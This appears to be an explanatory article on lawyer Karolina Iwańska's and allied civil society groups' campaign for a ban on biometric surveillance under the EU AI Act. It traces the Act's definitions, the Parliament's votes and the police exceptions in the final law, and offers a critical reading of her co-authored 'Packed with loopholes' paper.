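# Karolina Iwańska's advocacy for limits on biometric surveillance under the EU AI Act

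## Who Karolina Iwańska is and what the dispute is about

Karolina Iwańska is a human rights lawyer at the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), an organisation in The Hague that works on the legal protection of civic freedoms. She leads its EU digital rights work, including its advocacy on the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Part of this advocacy concerned biometric surveillance, which uses faces, voices, gaits and other bodily data to identify or classify people, often without their knowledge. Civil society groups wanted the Act to ban most of it outright. The law the EU adopted in 2024 bans some uses and lets the police carry out others under conditions. The dispute continued after that. *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) reported the Italian deployment in October 2026, with the EU's Fundamental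 Rights Agency monitoring concerns about privacy and surveillance.

Iwańska worked on online advertising before biometrics. She was a lawyer and policy analyst at the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group in Warsaw, and a Mozilla EU Tech Policy Fellow in 2019/20. The Mozilla Foundation's *Karolina Iwańska* profile lists her November 2020 research on privacy-friendly advertising, which examined whether invasive tracking is the only way to fund online content, how it harms people and society, and what holds back the alternatives. Liquid Architecture's *Karolina Iwańska* entry, for an event in October 2020, places her at Panoptykon. She later joined ECNL as digital civic space advisor, but her public biographies don't say when. Forus' podcast *Digital Futures* (2024) introduced her by that title in December 2024, and ECNL's *Team* page now lists her as "Senior Legal Advisor - Digital".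 Her biography from the conference organiser CPDP adds that she represents ECNL at European Digital Rights (EDRi), the Brussels network that coordinated much of civil society's work on the AI Act.

ECNL specialises in the law on associations, non-profit organisations and public assemblies. According to Just Peace The Hague's *European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL)*, it works in more than 28 countries on the freedoms of association, assembly, participation and privacy, and it follows how security policy and technology affect them. ECNL's *Our partners* page records that its staff take part in the expert panel on freedom of assembly at the OSCE, the European security organisation. Facial recognition bears on this work because it can remove protesters' anonymity. People who join a march do not normally give their names, but a system that matches their faces against a database can identify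 them.

ECNL's *How does digital and AI-driven surveillance impact assembly and association rights?* argues that governments and companies use live and retrospective facial recognition, as well as emotion recognition, to track, identify and detain activists. It also argues that people who cannot find out where these tools are running become less willing to take part in politics. This effect is hard to measure because nobody can count the people who stayed at home. In its report on strategies against biometric surveillance, ECNL (2024) went further and called such systems "fundamentally incompatible with democracy and human rights". These are ECNL's positions as an organisation, not Iwańska's personal statements.

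### The campaign and the coalition

EDRi coordinated two joint efforts that matter here. One is Reclaim Your Face, a public campaign for a ban on biometric mass surveillance, which it defines as the blanket capture of everyone's biometric data in places such as streets, stations, shops and sports venues. Activists in five European countries launched the campaign in November 2020. They were building on national successes in Italy, Greece, the Netherlands, the Czech Republic and Serbia, according to Statewatch's *New campaign demands EU-wide ban on live facial recognition in public spaces*. At the end of March 2021, Reclaim Your Face's *Transparency* (2021) page listed 22 lead organisations, each authorised to represent the campaign in its own region, and 32 supporting partners.

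The campaign ran a European Citizens' Initiative, the EU's official form of petition. If an initiative collects a million signatures, with minimum numbers in at least seven countries, the European Commission must meet the organisers and give an official response. The campaign's petition ran from January 2021 to 1 August 2022 and collected almost 80,000 signatures, nearly 30,000 of them from Germany. In Reclaim Your Face's *Goodbye ECI, hello AI Act negotiations!* (2022), the organisers pointed out that only six of the 90 initiatives ever started had reached the threshold, all of them with targeted social media advertising, which this campaign refused to buy on principle. That is a fair explanation for the shortfall, but it meant the Commission did not have to respond. By then, the campaign had a coalition of 76 organisations from 20 member states, and members of the European Parliament were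 listening to it.

Panoptykon was one of the campaign's lead organisations, and ECNL was a campaign partner, the looser form of support. The campaign's lists include organisations, not their employees, so they don't show what Iwańska herself did for the campaign, at Panoptykon or afterwards.

The other effort was the coalition on the AI Act, which dealt with the whole law, not only biometrics. ECNL and Panoptykon are both full members of EDRi, which, according to EDRi's *Our Network*, gives them a vote in the general assembly and an equal voice in the network's political positions. ECNL's part in the joint texts seems to have grown over time. When 115 organisations published a statement on the draft law in November 2021, Statewatch's *EU* news item listed ten drafters, including Panoptykon but not ECNL. By the time negotiations on the final text began in 2023, ECNL and Panoptykon were both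 among the thirteen drafters of Access Now's *A civil society statement on fundamental rights*. ECNL also drafted and coordinated an open letter on the AI Act and the rule of law with the Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties) and the European Civic Forum. Liberties reported that more than 60 organisations signed it.

Given her post, Iwańska very probably had a hand in some of this. But the 2023 statement lists only organisations' names and doesn't show which demands she drafted, argued for or would have put differently. *Towards an AI Act that serves people and society* (Iwańska, Skoric and colleagues, 2024), a report on how to enforce the Act, lists her first among its five authors, all from ECNL. The European AI & Society Fund, a grant-maker, commissioned the report, and its acknowledgements thank the members of the EDRi-coordinated coalition. Its views can be attributed to Iwańska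 jointly with her four colleagues.

### What counts as biometric surveillance

Much of the dispute turns on definitions, because the Act treats very differently some techniques that would look the same to a passer-by. Article 3 of the Act defines them as follows:

- Remote biometric identification, or RBI (Article 3(41)), is identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database.
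- Real-time RBI (Article 3(42)) is RBI in which capture, comparison and identification all happen without significant delay. Short delays still count as real-time, so that nobody can escape the rules by holding back a video feed for a moment.
- Post RBI (Article 3(43)), also called retrospective identification, is all other RBI. In practice it means searching recorded material.
- Emotion recognition (Article 3(39)) is identifying or inferring people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data.
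- Biometric categorisation (Article 3(40)) is assigning people to categories on the basis of their biometric data, unless this is a side feature of another commercial service and strictly necessary for technical reasons. A filter that lets a shopper preview a product on their own face is the standard example of that exclusion.

A phone that unlocks by recognising its owner's face does none of these things. It compares one face with one stored template, which engineers call verification or one-to-one matching. EDRi's *Remote biometric identification* (2023), a guide for lawmakers, lists the features that make this generally acceptable: the template stays on the device, the owner starts the process knowingly, and the owner can use a PIN instead. The campaigners did not object to such verification, provided that it met data protection rules. But they warned that some suppliers sell identification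 systems as verification, presumably because the term sounds harmless.

A railway station camera that checks passing faces against a police watchlist is an example of real-time remote biometric identification (RBI). Even if the police are looking for one man, the software has to scan everyone who walks by to find him, so EDRi prefers to describe this as many-to-many matching. EDRi interprets "remote" as a combination of physical distance and the chance that people do not know what is happening, with no fixed distance in metres. An airport that uses ceiling cameras to pick out people who have not enrolled is carrying out remote identification on everyone in the hall, whereas a kiosk that checks a traveller who enrolled in advance is not.

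Article 5(1)(h) of the Act prohibits real-time RBI in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement, with exceptions that a later section sets out. According to *Prohibited practices*, a guide by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur that follows the Commission's non-binding guidelines, the prohibition covers only the use of such systems, so a company may still sell them. It also does not apply to a supermarket that scans its customers for its own purposes. Those customers have to rely on the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, which forbids most processing of biometric data but has its own exceptions.

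If the police instead run yesterday's footage of a demonstration through the same software against the same watchlist, they are using post RBI. Article 5 does not prohibit this, and the Act regulates it as a high-risk use. It differs from the station camera example only in the delay. EDRi sees no meaningful difference between live and post RBI for people's rights, and this became one of the main points of contention in the negotiations.

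Emotion recognition software can guess whether a traveller is nervous without identifying them or checking a watchlist. Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act prohibits emotion recognition only at the workplace and in education, with an exception for medical and safety reasons, so the ban would protect a ticket clerk but not a passenger. Lawmakers limited it to these settings because of the imbalance of power between employers and workers, or schools and students. They also worried that expressions of emotion vary across cultures and situations, and even within one person (recital 44, in the Act's explanatory preamble), a concern that applies equally to passengers. Detecting a physical state such as tiredness does not count as emotion recognition under the Act.

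If the same camera sorted travellers by presumed ethnicity, that would be biometric categorisation. Article 5(1)(g) prohibits systems that categorise individuals to work out their race, their sexual orientation or sex life, their religion or philosophical convictions, their politics, or whether they belong to a trade union. Age and gender are not on the list, so the ban does not cover an advertising screen that changes its display according to either. It also does not cover the labelling and filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets, including by the police.

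### The tiers of the Act and its path into law

Which of these rules applies to a system depends on its risk tier. Iwańska and her co-authors describe four tiers. Article 5 prohibits eight practices that pose an unacceptable risk. High-risk systems may go on the market if they meet requirements on security, transparency and quality and pass a conformity assessment. The Act requires only transparency for limited-risk systems and sets no requirements for minimal-risk ones. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have separate rules. The Act also divides duties between the provider, who develops a system or has it developed and puts it on the market, and the deployer, who uses it. In the station example, a technology company would be the provider and the police force the deployer. Some deployers, mainly public authorities, must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before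 using a high-risk system. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

For a campaigner, the line between the top two tiers matters most, because police may not use a prohibited system but may use a high-risk one if they complete the required paperwork. The Bundesnetzagentur notes that most systems that fall under an exception to a prohibition move into the high-risk tier and become lawful if the deployer meets the conditions.

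The two sides had similar views of the harm. Recital 32 states that live identification in public affects the private life of a large part of the population, can create a feeling of constant surveillance, may discourage people from assembling, and can produce biased results when the technology errs. Recital 33 states that the benefit still outweighs the risk where the use is strictly necessary for a substantial public interest and the law defines the situations narrowly. The campaigners rejected that conclusion, and EDRi compared any exception, however small, to drilling a hole in a bucket.

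The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws such as the AI Act. The Parliament, whose members voters elect directly, and the Council, which consists of ministers from the national governments, then each adopt a position. Negotiators from all three institutions work out a common text in closed meetings called trilogues, and the Parliament and the Council vote on the result. The Commission's first draft of the AI Act banned real-time remote biometric identification (RBI) only for the police, and it already included a list of exceptions. In EDRi's assessment, the Council's position would have weakened even that ban, despite dissent from Germany and reportedly from Austria. The Parliament backed a full ban on real-time use, but Biometric Update's *Real time remote biometrics banned in EU* reported that the final compromise departed from that position.

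| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act |
| December 2022 | The Council agrees its position |
| June 2023 | The Parliament adopts its position; trilogue negotiations follow |
| December 2023 | Negotiators reach a provisional agreement after a three-day session |
| February 2024 | Negotiators settle the technical details |
| March 2024 | The Parliament passes the law |
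| May 2024 | The Council gives final approval |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force, with its duties to apply in phases |

The prohibitions in Article 5 came early in that phased schedule and have applied since 2 February 2025.

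## The case for a full ban and the Parliament's position

### The Commission's proposal and the open letter

In its April 2021 proposal, the Commission banned the police from using real-time RBI in publicly accessible spaces unless they strictly needed it for one of three purposes. The European Parliament's *Texts adopted* (2023) prints the Commission's wording next to the Parliament's amendments. The purposes were:

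- searching for specific potential victims of crime, including missing children;
- preventing a terrorist attack or a specific, substantial and imminent threat to people's lives or safety;
- finding or prosecuting someone suspected of an offence on the European arrest warrant list, if its maximum sentence was at least three years.

Each use needed prior approval from a court or an independent authority, although in urgent cases the police could start without it and request it afterwards. Each use also had to be limited in time, place and the people sought. Countries did not have to allow these uses, and a government that wanted its police to have live facial recognition would first have to pass a national law.

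EDRi saw three gaps in the proposed ban. It left out post RBI, which EDRi considered far more common than live use. It applied only to law enforcement, so a local council, a supermarket or a university could go on scanning people. EDRi also thought the exceptions were wide enough to serve as a blueprint for mass surveillance. EDRi's *European Parliament draws red line against biometric surveillance society* (2023) gave the example of cameras on every street looking for people who smuggle exotic plants. "Every street" ignores the proposal's limits on time and place, but the point about plants is fair. EU governments drew up the arrest warrant list, with its 32 categories of offence, to speed up the surrender of suspects between countries, not to identify crimes grave enough to justify scanning a crowd.

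Like the campaigners, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, found the proposal weak. Biometric Update's *European data protection regulator argues biometric surveillance restrictions not strong enough* reported that he wanted a ban in public spaces that also covered private companies. At that stage, only 40 of the 705 members of the European Parliament (MEPs) had called for an outright ban.

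On 10 May 2022, 53 organisations sent MEPs an open letter from Reclaim Your Face, published by one of the signatories, the free-expression group Article 19 (2022). ECNL and Panoptykon both signed, but Iwańska was not among the three people who signed in their own names. The signatories asked MEPs to extend the ban to all public and private actors and to all real-time and post RBI in publicly accessible spaces, and to delete the exceptions. They also wanted "remote" to be defined by what an installation could do. Use would count as remote if cameras at a distance could scan several people, possibly without their knowledge, even if there was a warning sign.

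Their wording on the other techniques was softer. They objected only to "discriminatory or manipulative" forms of biometric categorisation. They wanted MEPs to deal properly with the risks of emotion recognition but did not call for a ban.

Campaigners from four countries also met the MEPs working on the law. Reclaim Your Face reported that, after the meeting, Dragoș Tudorache, a liberal and one of the two MEPs leading the Parliament's work on the Act, promised to table amendments for a wider ban. It later said that 24 MEPs, representing 158 MEPs, supported a complete ban.

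### The argument for a ban

The campaign argued roughly that RBI has to scan everyone to find one person, which ends anonymity in public and makes people less willing to protest or meet. It also argued that mistakes and police attention fall hardest on minorities, and that only a ban is enough because safeguards cannot repair these harms. This summary combines arguments from EDRi, the open letter and the campaign's allies, and none of these texts bears Iwańska's name.

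Live RBI scans everyone, and Patrick Breyer, a German Pirate Party MEP who supported the campaign, used this against the exceptions in his statement *Historic vote* (2023). Whether post RBI does the same depends on how the police use it. They scan the whole crowd if they run a full day of station footage through the software, but they search for one person if they compare a single still of a man breaking a window with their database. Menéndez González and Mobilio (2025), in *Next Democratic Frontiers for Facial Recognition Technology (FRT)*, note that people have traditionally seen live use as more dangerous because it allows mass surveillance, while post use is usually targeted.

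Even when a scan finds no match and the police delete it at once, the person scanned loses the assurance of staying unknown. A system with a watchlist of 200 people can identify only those 200, but the people it scans cannot check who is on the list, and the police can add to it.

Stored footage makes this worse. EDRi argued that the police could use it to work out where someone went and whom they met over weeks, months or even years, which might scare off a journalist's source or a patient. The Commission considered that the extra time in post RBI reduces the risks. A comment article in Euronews (2023) rejected this, arguing that a delay does not restore anonymity. Whether extra time helps depends on the harm. It lets an officer check a doubtful match before arresting anyone, but it does not help a person who wanted nobody to know that they had been at a meeting.

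The signatories of the open letter pointed to Russia, Serbia and Hong Kong, where the use of RBI, or sometimes only the fear of it, had suppressed protesters and political opponents. In July 2023, three weeks after the Parliament's vote, the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia in *Glukhin v. Russia*, a case about a peaceful protester whom the Moscow police had traced with facial recognition. Menéndez González and Mobilio cite the case as evidence that the technology can be used to repress dissent. These examples show what a hostile government can do with RBI, but they are much weaker evidence of how many people in an EU country would avoid a march because of cameras that the police may switch on only with a judge's approval.

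Patrick Breyer spoke of false alarm rates as high as 99%. Even a fairly accurate system can produce that figure when very few of the people it scans are on the watchlist. Suppose that 100,000 people walk through a station, one of them is on the watchlist, and the software wrongly matches one person in a thousand. The police get about 100 false alarms and at most one correct one, so about 99% of the alarms are false. If the error rate fell to one in 100,000, they would get about one false alarm and one correct one.

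Accuracy has improved greatly. Menéndez González and Mobilio write that older systems could not recognise people who were moving, looking away or wearing glasses or hats, and that AI changed this. The argument based on errors therefore gets weaker as the technology improves, although EDRi is right that larger databases increase the chance of a false match. But the case for a ban does not depend on errors, because the police can still put more cameras in minority neighbourhoods, and better software makes the loss of anonymity more complete.

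The main disagreement is over whether safeguards can work. Amnesty International (2023) held that no technical or other fix could make RBI compatible with human rights law. Biometric Update's *Public surveillance biometrics in Europe could be crushed* reported a more practical worry from the Supervisor's office, that once the equipment is in place for missing children or terrorist threats, the authorities may find other uses for it. Breyer added that many people are always wanted on warrants, so there would never be a reason to switch off a system for finding them.

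These are predictions about how institutions behave, and a strict court could prove them wrong in a particular country. But the Supervisor's worry is hard to dismiss, because the equipment has to be in place before an emergency. Some civil society groups asked for less than a full ban. According to Biometric Update's *Recommendations on remote biometric identification from CDT Europe*, the Center for Democracy and Technology's European office focused on banning untargeted real-time scanning of crowds.

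### The case for limited police use

The most influential example in the Parliament was a missing child. The Irish Times' *Battle over facial recognition as EU makes groundbreaking AI law* (2023) raised the question of whether the police should be allowed to scan faces in public places to find the child when every moment counts. The European People's Party (EPP), the centre-right group and the largest in the Parliament, thought they should. Agence Europe's *On eve of European Parliament vote on ‘AI Act’, EPP lobbying* reported on the debate of 13 June 2023, in which the French MEP Geoffroy Didier accused the other groups of putting ideology before safety. His Dutch colleague Jeroen Lenaers defended the Commission's exceptions as balanced and targeted.

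Police officers similarly argued that they would use the technology only in specific situations and would not screen the population, according to ZPP's *Position of the Chief Expert in digital economy* (2022), from a Polish employers' union. ZPP added that criminals exploit the EU's open borders, and cited Europol's figure that 70% of organised criminal groups work in more than three member states. Cross-border crime is a good reason for police forces to share data, but it has little to do with live cameras. The Council wanted wider exceptions than the Commission did, including for threats to critical infrastructure and to people's health, according to Biometric Update's *Rights group says EU biometric surveillance still under debate*.

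Opponents answered that the benefits were unproven. Breyer said real-time biometric surveillance had never prevented a terrorist attack, and EDRi said the security industry had no public evidence that its systems kept people safer. Petar Vitanov, a Bulgarian socialist MEP, expected that people who wanted to hide would succeed and that innocent people would suffer. EDRi also cited the Supervisor's warning that police routinely use terrorism and missing children to justify near-permanent surveillance.

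This reply works better against the exceptions for terrorism and wanted suspects than against the one for missing children. There is always some threat or suspect, so those searches have no natural end. A search for one child can be short and local, and a judge could supervise it. Under a full ban, the police may find some children later, or not at all. Supporters of the ban had to argue that this was worth accepting to keep scanning equipment out of public places.

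### Emotion recognition and categorisation

The main objection to emotion recognition is that it doesn't work. The European Parliament listed three weaknesses in a new recital to the Act. People do not reliably show an emotion through the same facial or bodily movements, so the software misses it (limited reliability). The same movement can go with different emotions, so a scowl may mean anger or concentration (lack of specificity). The software takes too little account of context and culture, so results from one setting may not hold in another (limited generalisability). MEPs considered the risk of abuse greatest in policing, border control, workplaces and education. But a bad inference is just as bad in a shop, and EDRi called it incoherent to ban the technique in some sectors and allow it in others.

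Biometric categorisation has some of the same scientific problems. Menéndez González and Mobilio report that critics have called the research behind it "physiognomic AI", after the old belief that character shows in the face, and accused it of perpetuating racism. But categorisation can also enable discrimination when the software works. If a system correctly sorts people at a station by ethnicity, a guard can stop members of one group more often, and better accuracy makes this easier. The case for banning categorisation is therefore stronger than the case for banning emotion recognition, which depends partly on the science being weak. If that science improved, the remaining objections to emotion recognition would be about intrusion.

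### What the Parliament adopted

The European Parliament's internal market and civil liberties committees voted on 11 May 2023. The Parliament's press release *AI Act* gives 84 votes in favour and 7 against, while its *Results of roll-call votes* (2023) lists 83 in favour, 7 against and 12 abstentions.

MEPs also voted separately on the biometric ban. Agence Europe's *MEPs ready to negotiate on artificial intelligence framework with EU Council* reported 58 votes in favour, 10 against and 36 abstentions, whereas Biometric Update's *EU committee passes AI bill on for plenary vote* cited Breyer's figures of 57 in favour, 36 against and 10 abstentions. Breyer's figures are more plausible because the EPP opposed the ban and 29 of its members took part in the final vote that day.

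The committee text already contained a concession to the EPP, which let the police use post RBI with a court's approval. The EPP therefore surprised other groups when it tabled amendments before the plenary vote to restore the Commission's exceptions for live use. All of them failed on 14 June 2023. The Irish Times reported 268 votes for the missing-persons exception and 300 against. Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso (2023) reported in *MEPs endorse blanket ban on live facial recognition in public spaces* that MEPs backed the ban without exceptions by 335 votes to 235 and rejected, by 327 to 233, an EPP recital stating that the benefits could outweigh the risks in extraordinary circumstances. These margins range from 32 to 100 votes, while EDRi put the range for the biometric votes at 38 to 94. MEPs then adopted the whole text by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions.

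| Technique | Commission, 2021 | Open letter, 2022 | Parliament, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time RBI in public spaces | Ban for police, with three exceptions | Ban for everyone, without exceptions | Ban on use by anyone, without exceptions |
| Post RBI in public spaces | No ban | Ban for everyone, without exceptions | Ban, except for police searches linked to a specific serious crime, with prior court approval |
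| Emotion recognition | No ban | Address the risks properly | Ban in policing, border control, workplaces and education |
| Biometric categorisation | No ban | Stop discriminatory or manipulative forms | Ban if based on sensitive or protected characteristics, except for approved therapy with consent |

The Parliament fell short of the open letter's demands on RBI because it allowed a narrow exception for retrospective use. The exception covered only targeted and strictly necessary searches connected to a crime that had already happened, and the offence had to be among those in Article 83(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, such as terrorism, human trafficking and organised crime. The police could not have used it to identify everyone at a past demonstration. Tudorache defended the result as balanced in Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position*, but EDRi was disappointed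 not to get a full ban.

The Parliament went further on emotion recognition than the letter had asked, though not as far as the campaign now wanted. *European Parliament on AI Act* (Social Europe, 2023), by two EDRi staff members, said the coalition would keep fighting for protection from all emotion recognition, all post RBI and automated behavioural detection in public. Behavioural detection software flags supposedly abnormal conduct without necessarily identifying anyone. A motion to ban it had failed by 277 votes to 306. The Parliament's ban on real-time RBI, like the final law's, covered only use, while Amnesty also wanted to prohibit development and sale.

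ECNL published a statement after each vote. Neither names Iwańska or any other staff member, so the positions in them can be attributed only to ECNL. *Hope on the horizon for digital civic space* (11 May 2023) welcomed the bans on RBI "both in real-time and after the capture of images" without mentioning the police exception. *Big win for fundamental rights* (14 June 2023) explained the exception and called the vote a success for civil society. It also described the real-time ban as covering "development and use", but the ban did not cover development.

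Both times, ECNL regretted that MEPs had done too little for migrants. It belonged to the #ProtectNotSurveil campaign, which wanted to ban two kinds of system at the borders: migration forecasts that authorities could use to turn people back illegally, and automated risk assessments that discriminate against individual travellers. The Parliament banned emotion recognition by border authorities but did not ban either of these systems.

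ECNL was also worried about the rules for high-risk systems, which would govern most of the biometric uses that the Parliament had not banned. Under the Parliament's text, a company could argue that its system posed no "significant" risk, and ECNL feared that companies would do so to avoid the requirements altogether. ECNL did not mention that the company would have to notify the national regulator, which would have three months to object. Its criticism of the Council was stronger, since the Council's text excluded every system for national security from the Act. The Parliament had included no such exemption, and its negotiators met the Council's that same evening.

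## The exceptions in the final law and Iwańska's criticism of them

### The December 2023 bargain

In the trilogue that ended on 9 December 2023, the Parliament's negotiators gave up the full ban on live facial recognition. The pressure for exceptions came mainly from national governments in the Council, though the EPP had also wanted them. The ban on live use was limited to law enforcement and had exceptions. Post RBI, which the Parliament had wanted to ban almost entirely, became a regulated high-risk use. The Parliament also dropped its ban on emotion recognition by police and border guards, and the Council got its exemption for national security.

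The Parliament did win some new bans. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), an academic analysis, notes that the final Act prohibits more than the Commission had proposed. The additions include bans on scraping faces from the internet or CCTV to build recognition databases, on emotion recognition at work and in education, and on sorting people by sensitive traits. The analysis credits groups such as EDRi and Access Now with an important role in protecting fundamental rights.

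After the deal, Svenja Hahn, a German liberal MEP, raised a dispute over post RBI. The Parliament had wanted to require a specific serious crime and a court's approval in advance, but the final Act accepts any criminal offence and lets the police request approval up to 48 hours late.

Iwańska criticised the final law in April 2024 in *Packed with loopholes* (Day, Iwańska and colleagues, 2024), which concluded that the Act fails to protect civic space and the rule of law and puts industry, security services and the police first. She wrote it with Jonathan Day and Eva Simon of Liberties and Kerttu Willamo of the European Civic Forum, so these are joint views. The web version, ECNL's *Packed with loopholes* (2024), has the same text but names only the three organisations.

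### Live identification by the police

Article 5(1)(h) lets the police use real-time RBI in publicly accessible spaces if this is strictly necessary for one of three purposes. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current wording. The purposes are:

- a targeted search for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing persons;
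- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to people's lives or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack that is present or foreseeable;
- locating or identifying someone suspected of an offence listed in Annex II, if its maximum sentence in that country is at least four years.

This exception is narrower than the Commission's proposal in some respects. The offence must carry a maximum sentence of at least four years, up from three, and Annex II lists 16 categories of offence, half as many as the arrest warrant list. The categories include terrorism, murder, rape, drug trafficking and armed robbery. Environmental crime is still on the list, so the smuggler of exotic plants in EDRi's example might still be covered in some countries.

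The Act does not give any police force the power to do this by itself. Suppose that the police want to use a railway station's cameras to find a kidnapped girl. Articles 5(2) to 5(7) require the following:

1. The country must have a law that allows live RBI for this purpose. Governments can permit all three purposes, some of them or none, and can set stricter rules than the Act does. They must notify the Commission of their rules within 30 days of adopting them.
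2. The police must complete a fundamental rights impact assessment and register the system in an EU database.
3. They must get approval from a court or an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding. It can approve the search only if there is objective evidence or clear indications that it is necessary and proportionate, and if the police keep the time, area and people sought to what is strictly necessary.
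4. They may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are specifically looking for. They may not take a decision that harms anyone's legal position solely because the software reported a match.
5. They must notify the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, and the data protection authority of each use. Both send annual reports to the Commission, which publishes aggregated figures.

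The fourth rule limits whom the police may look for, but the software still has to scan every passenger. That scanning was the campaign's main objection to live RBI, and none of the listed safeguards prevents it.

In an urgent case, the police can start real-time identification without approval if they request it within 24 hours, and they can register the system afterwards. If the court refuses, they must stop immediately and delete the data and the results. But recital 35, reproduced by the German data protection firm DATUREX, exempts from deletion any input that the police acquired lawfully under another law. If the station's ordinary CCTV had recorded the scene anyway, they could presumably keep the recording and search it later under the looser rules for retrospective identification (post RBI).

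Day and colleagues wrote that the police could also skip the impact assessment in urgent cases, but the Act does not allow this. In such cases, Article 5(2) lets the police delay only the registration, and Article 5(3) lets them delay only the approval. The mistake matters less than it seems because Article 27 requires the assessment only before a system's first use and lets deployers rely on earlier assessments in similar cases, so the police can prepare one in advance and use it in an emergency.

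Their criticism of the assessment's content is stronger. Article 27 requires a deployer to describe the risks and say what it will do if they occur, but it does not clearly require the deployer to decide whether the risks are acceptable. It also does not require the deployer to consult civil society or the people affected. The court's proportionality test when approving live RBI partly fills this gap, but the Act requires no such approval when border guards use emotion recognition.

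The paper's central claim is that the exceptions undermine the whole purpose of the ban and could let the authorities identify, harass or arrest protesters. Taking part in a protest is not one of the three purposes for which the law allows live RBI. But if the police expect a murder suspect at a demonstration, a court could approve a search there, and the cameras would scan everyone who came. How much of the ban is left therefore depends on national law and the courts. The paper calls the bans "empty declarations", which goes too far, because the police may not use live RBI at all in a country that passes no law allowing it.

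Day and colleagues also feared that governments would use the Act to legitimise face recognition through national laws, even though data protection authorities had already prohibited specific uses. Recital 39, also reproduced by DATUREX, confirms these prohibitions, but it refers to uses outside law enforcement, which the exceptions in Article 5 do not cover. Their concern is fairly weak as a legal argument about the police, but stronger as a political prediction, since a government that wants live facial recognition can now point to a list of purposes that the EU has accepted.

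### Searches of recorded footage

Article 26(10) governs police use of post RBI. It is one of the rules for high-risk systems, which did not take effect with the prohibitions in February 2025. Its conditions are looser than those for live use in almost every respect.

| | Live RBI | Post RBI |
|---|---|---|
| Offence needed to search for a suspect | Listed in Annex II, with a maximum sentence of at least four years | Any criminal offence |
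| Who approves | A court or an independent administrative authority | A court, or an administrative authority subject to judicial review |
| Deadline for requesting approval | In advance, or within 24 hours if urgent | In advance, or within 48 hours |
| Use that needs no approval | None | First identification of a potential suspect from objective, verifiable facts linked to the offence |
| Reporting | Authorities report to the Commission, which publishes aggregated figures | Police report annually to national authorities |

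An important exemption lets the police identify a suspect for the first time without approval. If they have a picture of a man breaking a window but no name, they can compare it with their database. They need approval when they already have a suspect and want to trace him through recorded footage. It is at least sensible to require approval for tracing rather than for a first identification, because following a known person through weeks of recordings reveals far more about their life than putting a name to one picture.

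The Act forbids the police to use post RBI in an untargeted way, without any link to a crime, a criminal proceeding, a genuine threat of a crime or a missing person. They could not identify everyone at a peaceful march just to list their names. If someone at the march broke a window, the police would have a link to a crime. The remaining protection would be the rule that each use must be strictly necessary for investigating that specific offence, and much would depend on how many faces an officer thought it necessary to check.

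Day and colleagues say surprisingly little about these conditions, given how much the campaign had cared about post RBI. They are more concerned that a provider can decide that its own system is not high-risk, for example because it only performs a preparatory task, and that the deployer's duties then no longer apply either. Article 6(3) does permit this, but not for systems that profile people, which probably include most emotion recognition systems. The provider must also document its reasoning and register the system. It is less clear whether the exclusion covers face matching, because putting a name to a face is not obviously profiling.

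*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, which amended the Act in July 2026, simplified this registration but kept it. It also banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. It left the biometric bans unchanged.

### Emotion recognition and categorisation

The final Act bans emotion recognition only at work and in education. Day and colleagues point out that police, migration authorities and courts can therefore still use it, despite evidence of serious harm and the doubtful science behind it. The Act classifies such systems as high-risk.

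They overstate the gap when they write that the Act prohibits no use of AI in migration. The Act has no ban specific to migration, but its general bans on scraping faces and on inferring sensitive traits contain no exception for border authorities. They also write that AI used in the EU's large migration databases, such as Eurodac, which holds asylum seekers' fingerprints, does not have to comply with the Act before 2030.

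Before the Commission published its guidelines on the prohibitions on 4 February 2025, more than 20 civil rights organisations had asked it to put human rights first and improve the protections on biometric systems, as Biometric Update reported in *Rights groups urge priority to human rights in AI Act implementation*. The medical and safety exceptions to the ban on emotion recognition are narrow under the guidelines, according to Pingen's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025). An employer who wanted to monitor staff for stress would therefore struggle to call it a safety measure. But the guidelines could not extend the ban to a police station or a border post, because the Act limits it to two settings.

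The ban on biometric categorisation is harder to interpret. Day and colleagues say that it has a "blanket exception for law enforcement". The ban excludes labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets "or categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". If the last phrase is a separate exception, the police can categorise anyone, and Day and colleagues are right. If it still refers to lawfully acquired datasets, the police can only sort material that they already hold lawfully.

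The second reading is much more likely. Recital 30, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 30 AI systems for biometric categorisation*, refers to labelling, filtering or categorising lawfully acquired datasets, such as sorting images by hair or eye colour. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) also describe the exception as covering lawfully acquired datasets, "including in the area of law enforcement". The Bundesnetzagentur explains that the ban on categorisation for law enforcement has its own legal basis in the EU treaties, and a separate basis would make little sense if the police were exempt.

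Under the guidelines' narrow reading, the police may sort an archive of photographs by hair colour but may not use a station camera to guess travellers' religion. The guidelines came out ten months after the paper and do not bind the courts, so a police force could still argue for the wider reading until the EU's Court of Justice rules on it. The recital's examples are harmless, but the clause does not list which labels the police may use. Even the narrow reading therefore leaves unclear whether they may sort an archive by more sensitive labels, such as presumed ethnicity.

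### The Paris Olympics cameras

Day and colleagues illustrate the supposed police exception with the video system that France introduced to identify security threats at the 2024 Paris Olympics. This is a poor example because categorisation under the Act depends on biometric data, and the French law that authorised the cameras ruled out facial recognition and the processing of biometric data. The software looked for events such as abandoned bags and dangerous crowding. Civil society groups disputed that the system avoided biometric data, because software that detects behaviour has to analyse people's bodies and movements.

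Even if the critics were right about that, the ban in Article 5(1)(g) would not apply, because it covers only inferences about a list of sensitive traits. Suspicious movement is not on that list, so France did not need an exception for the police.

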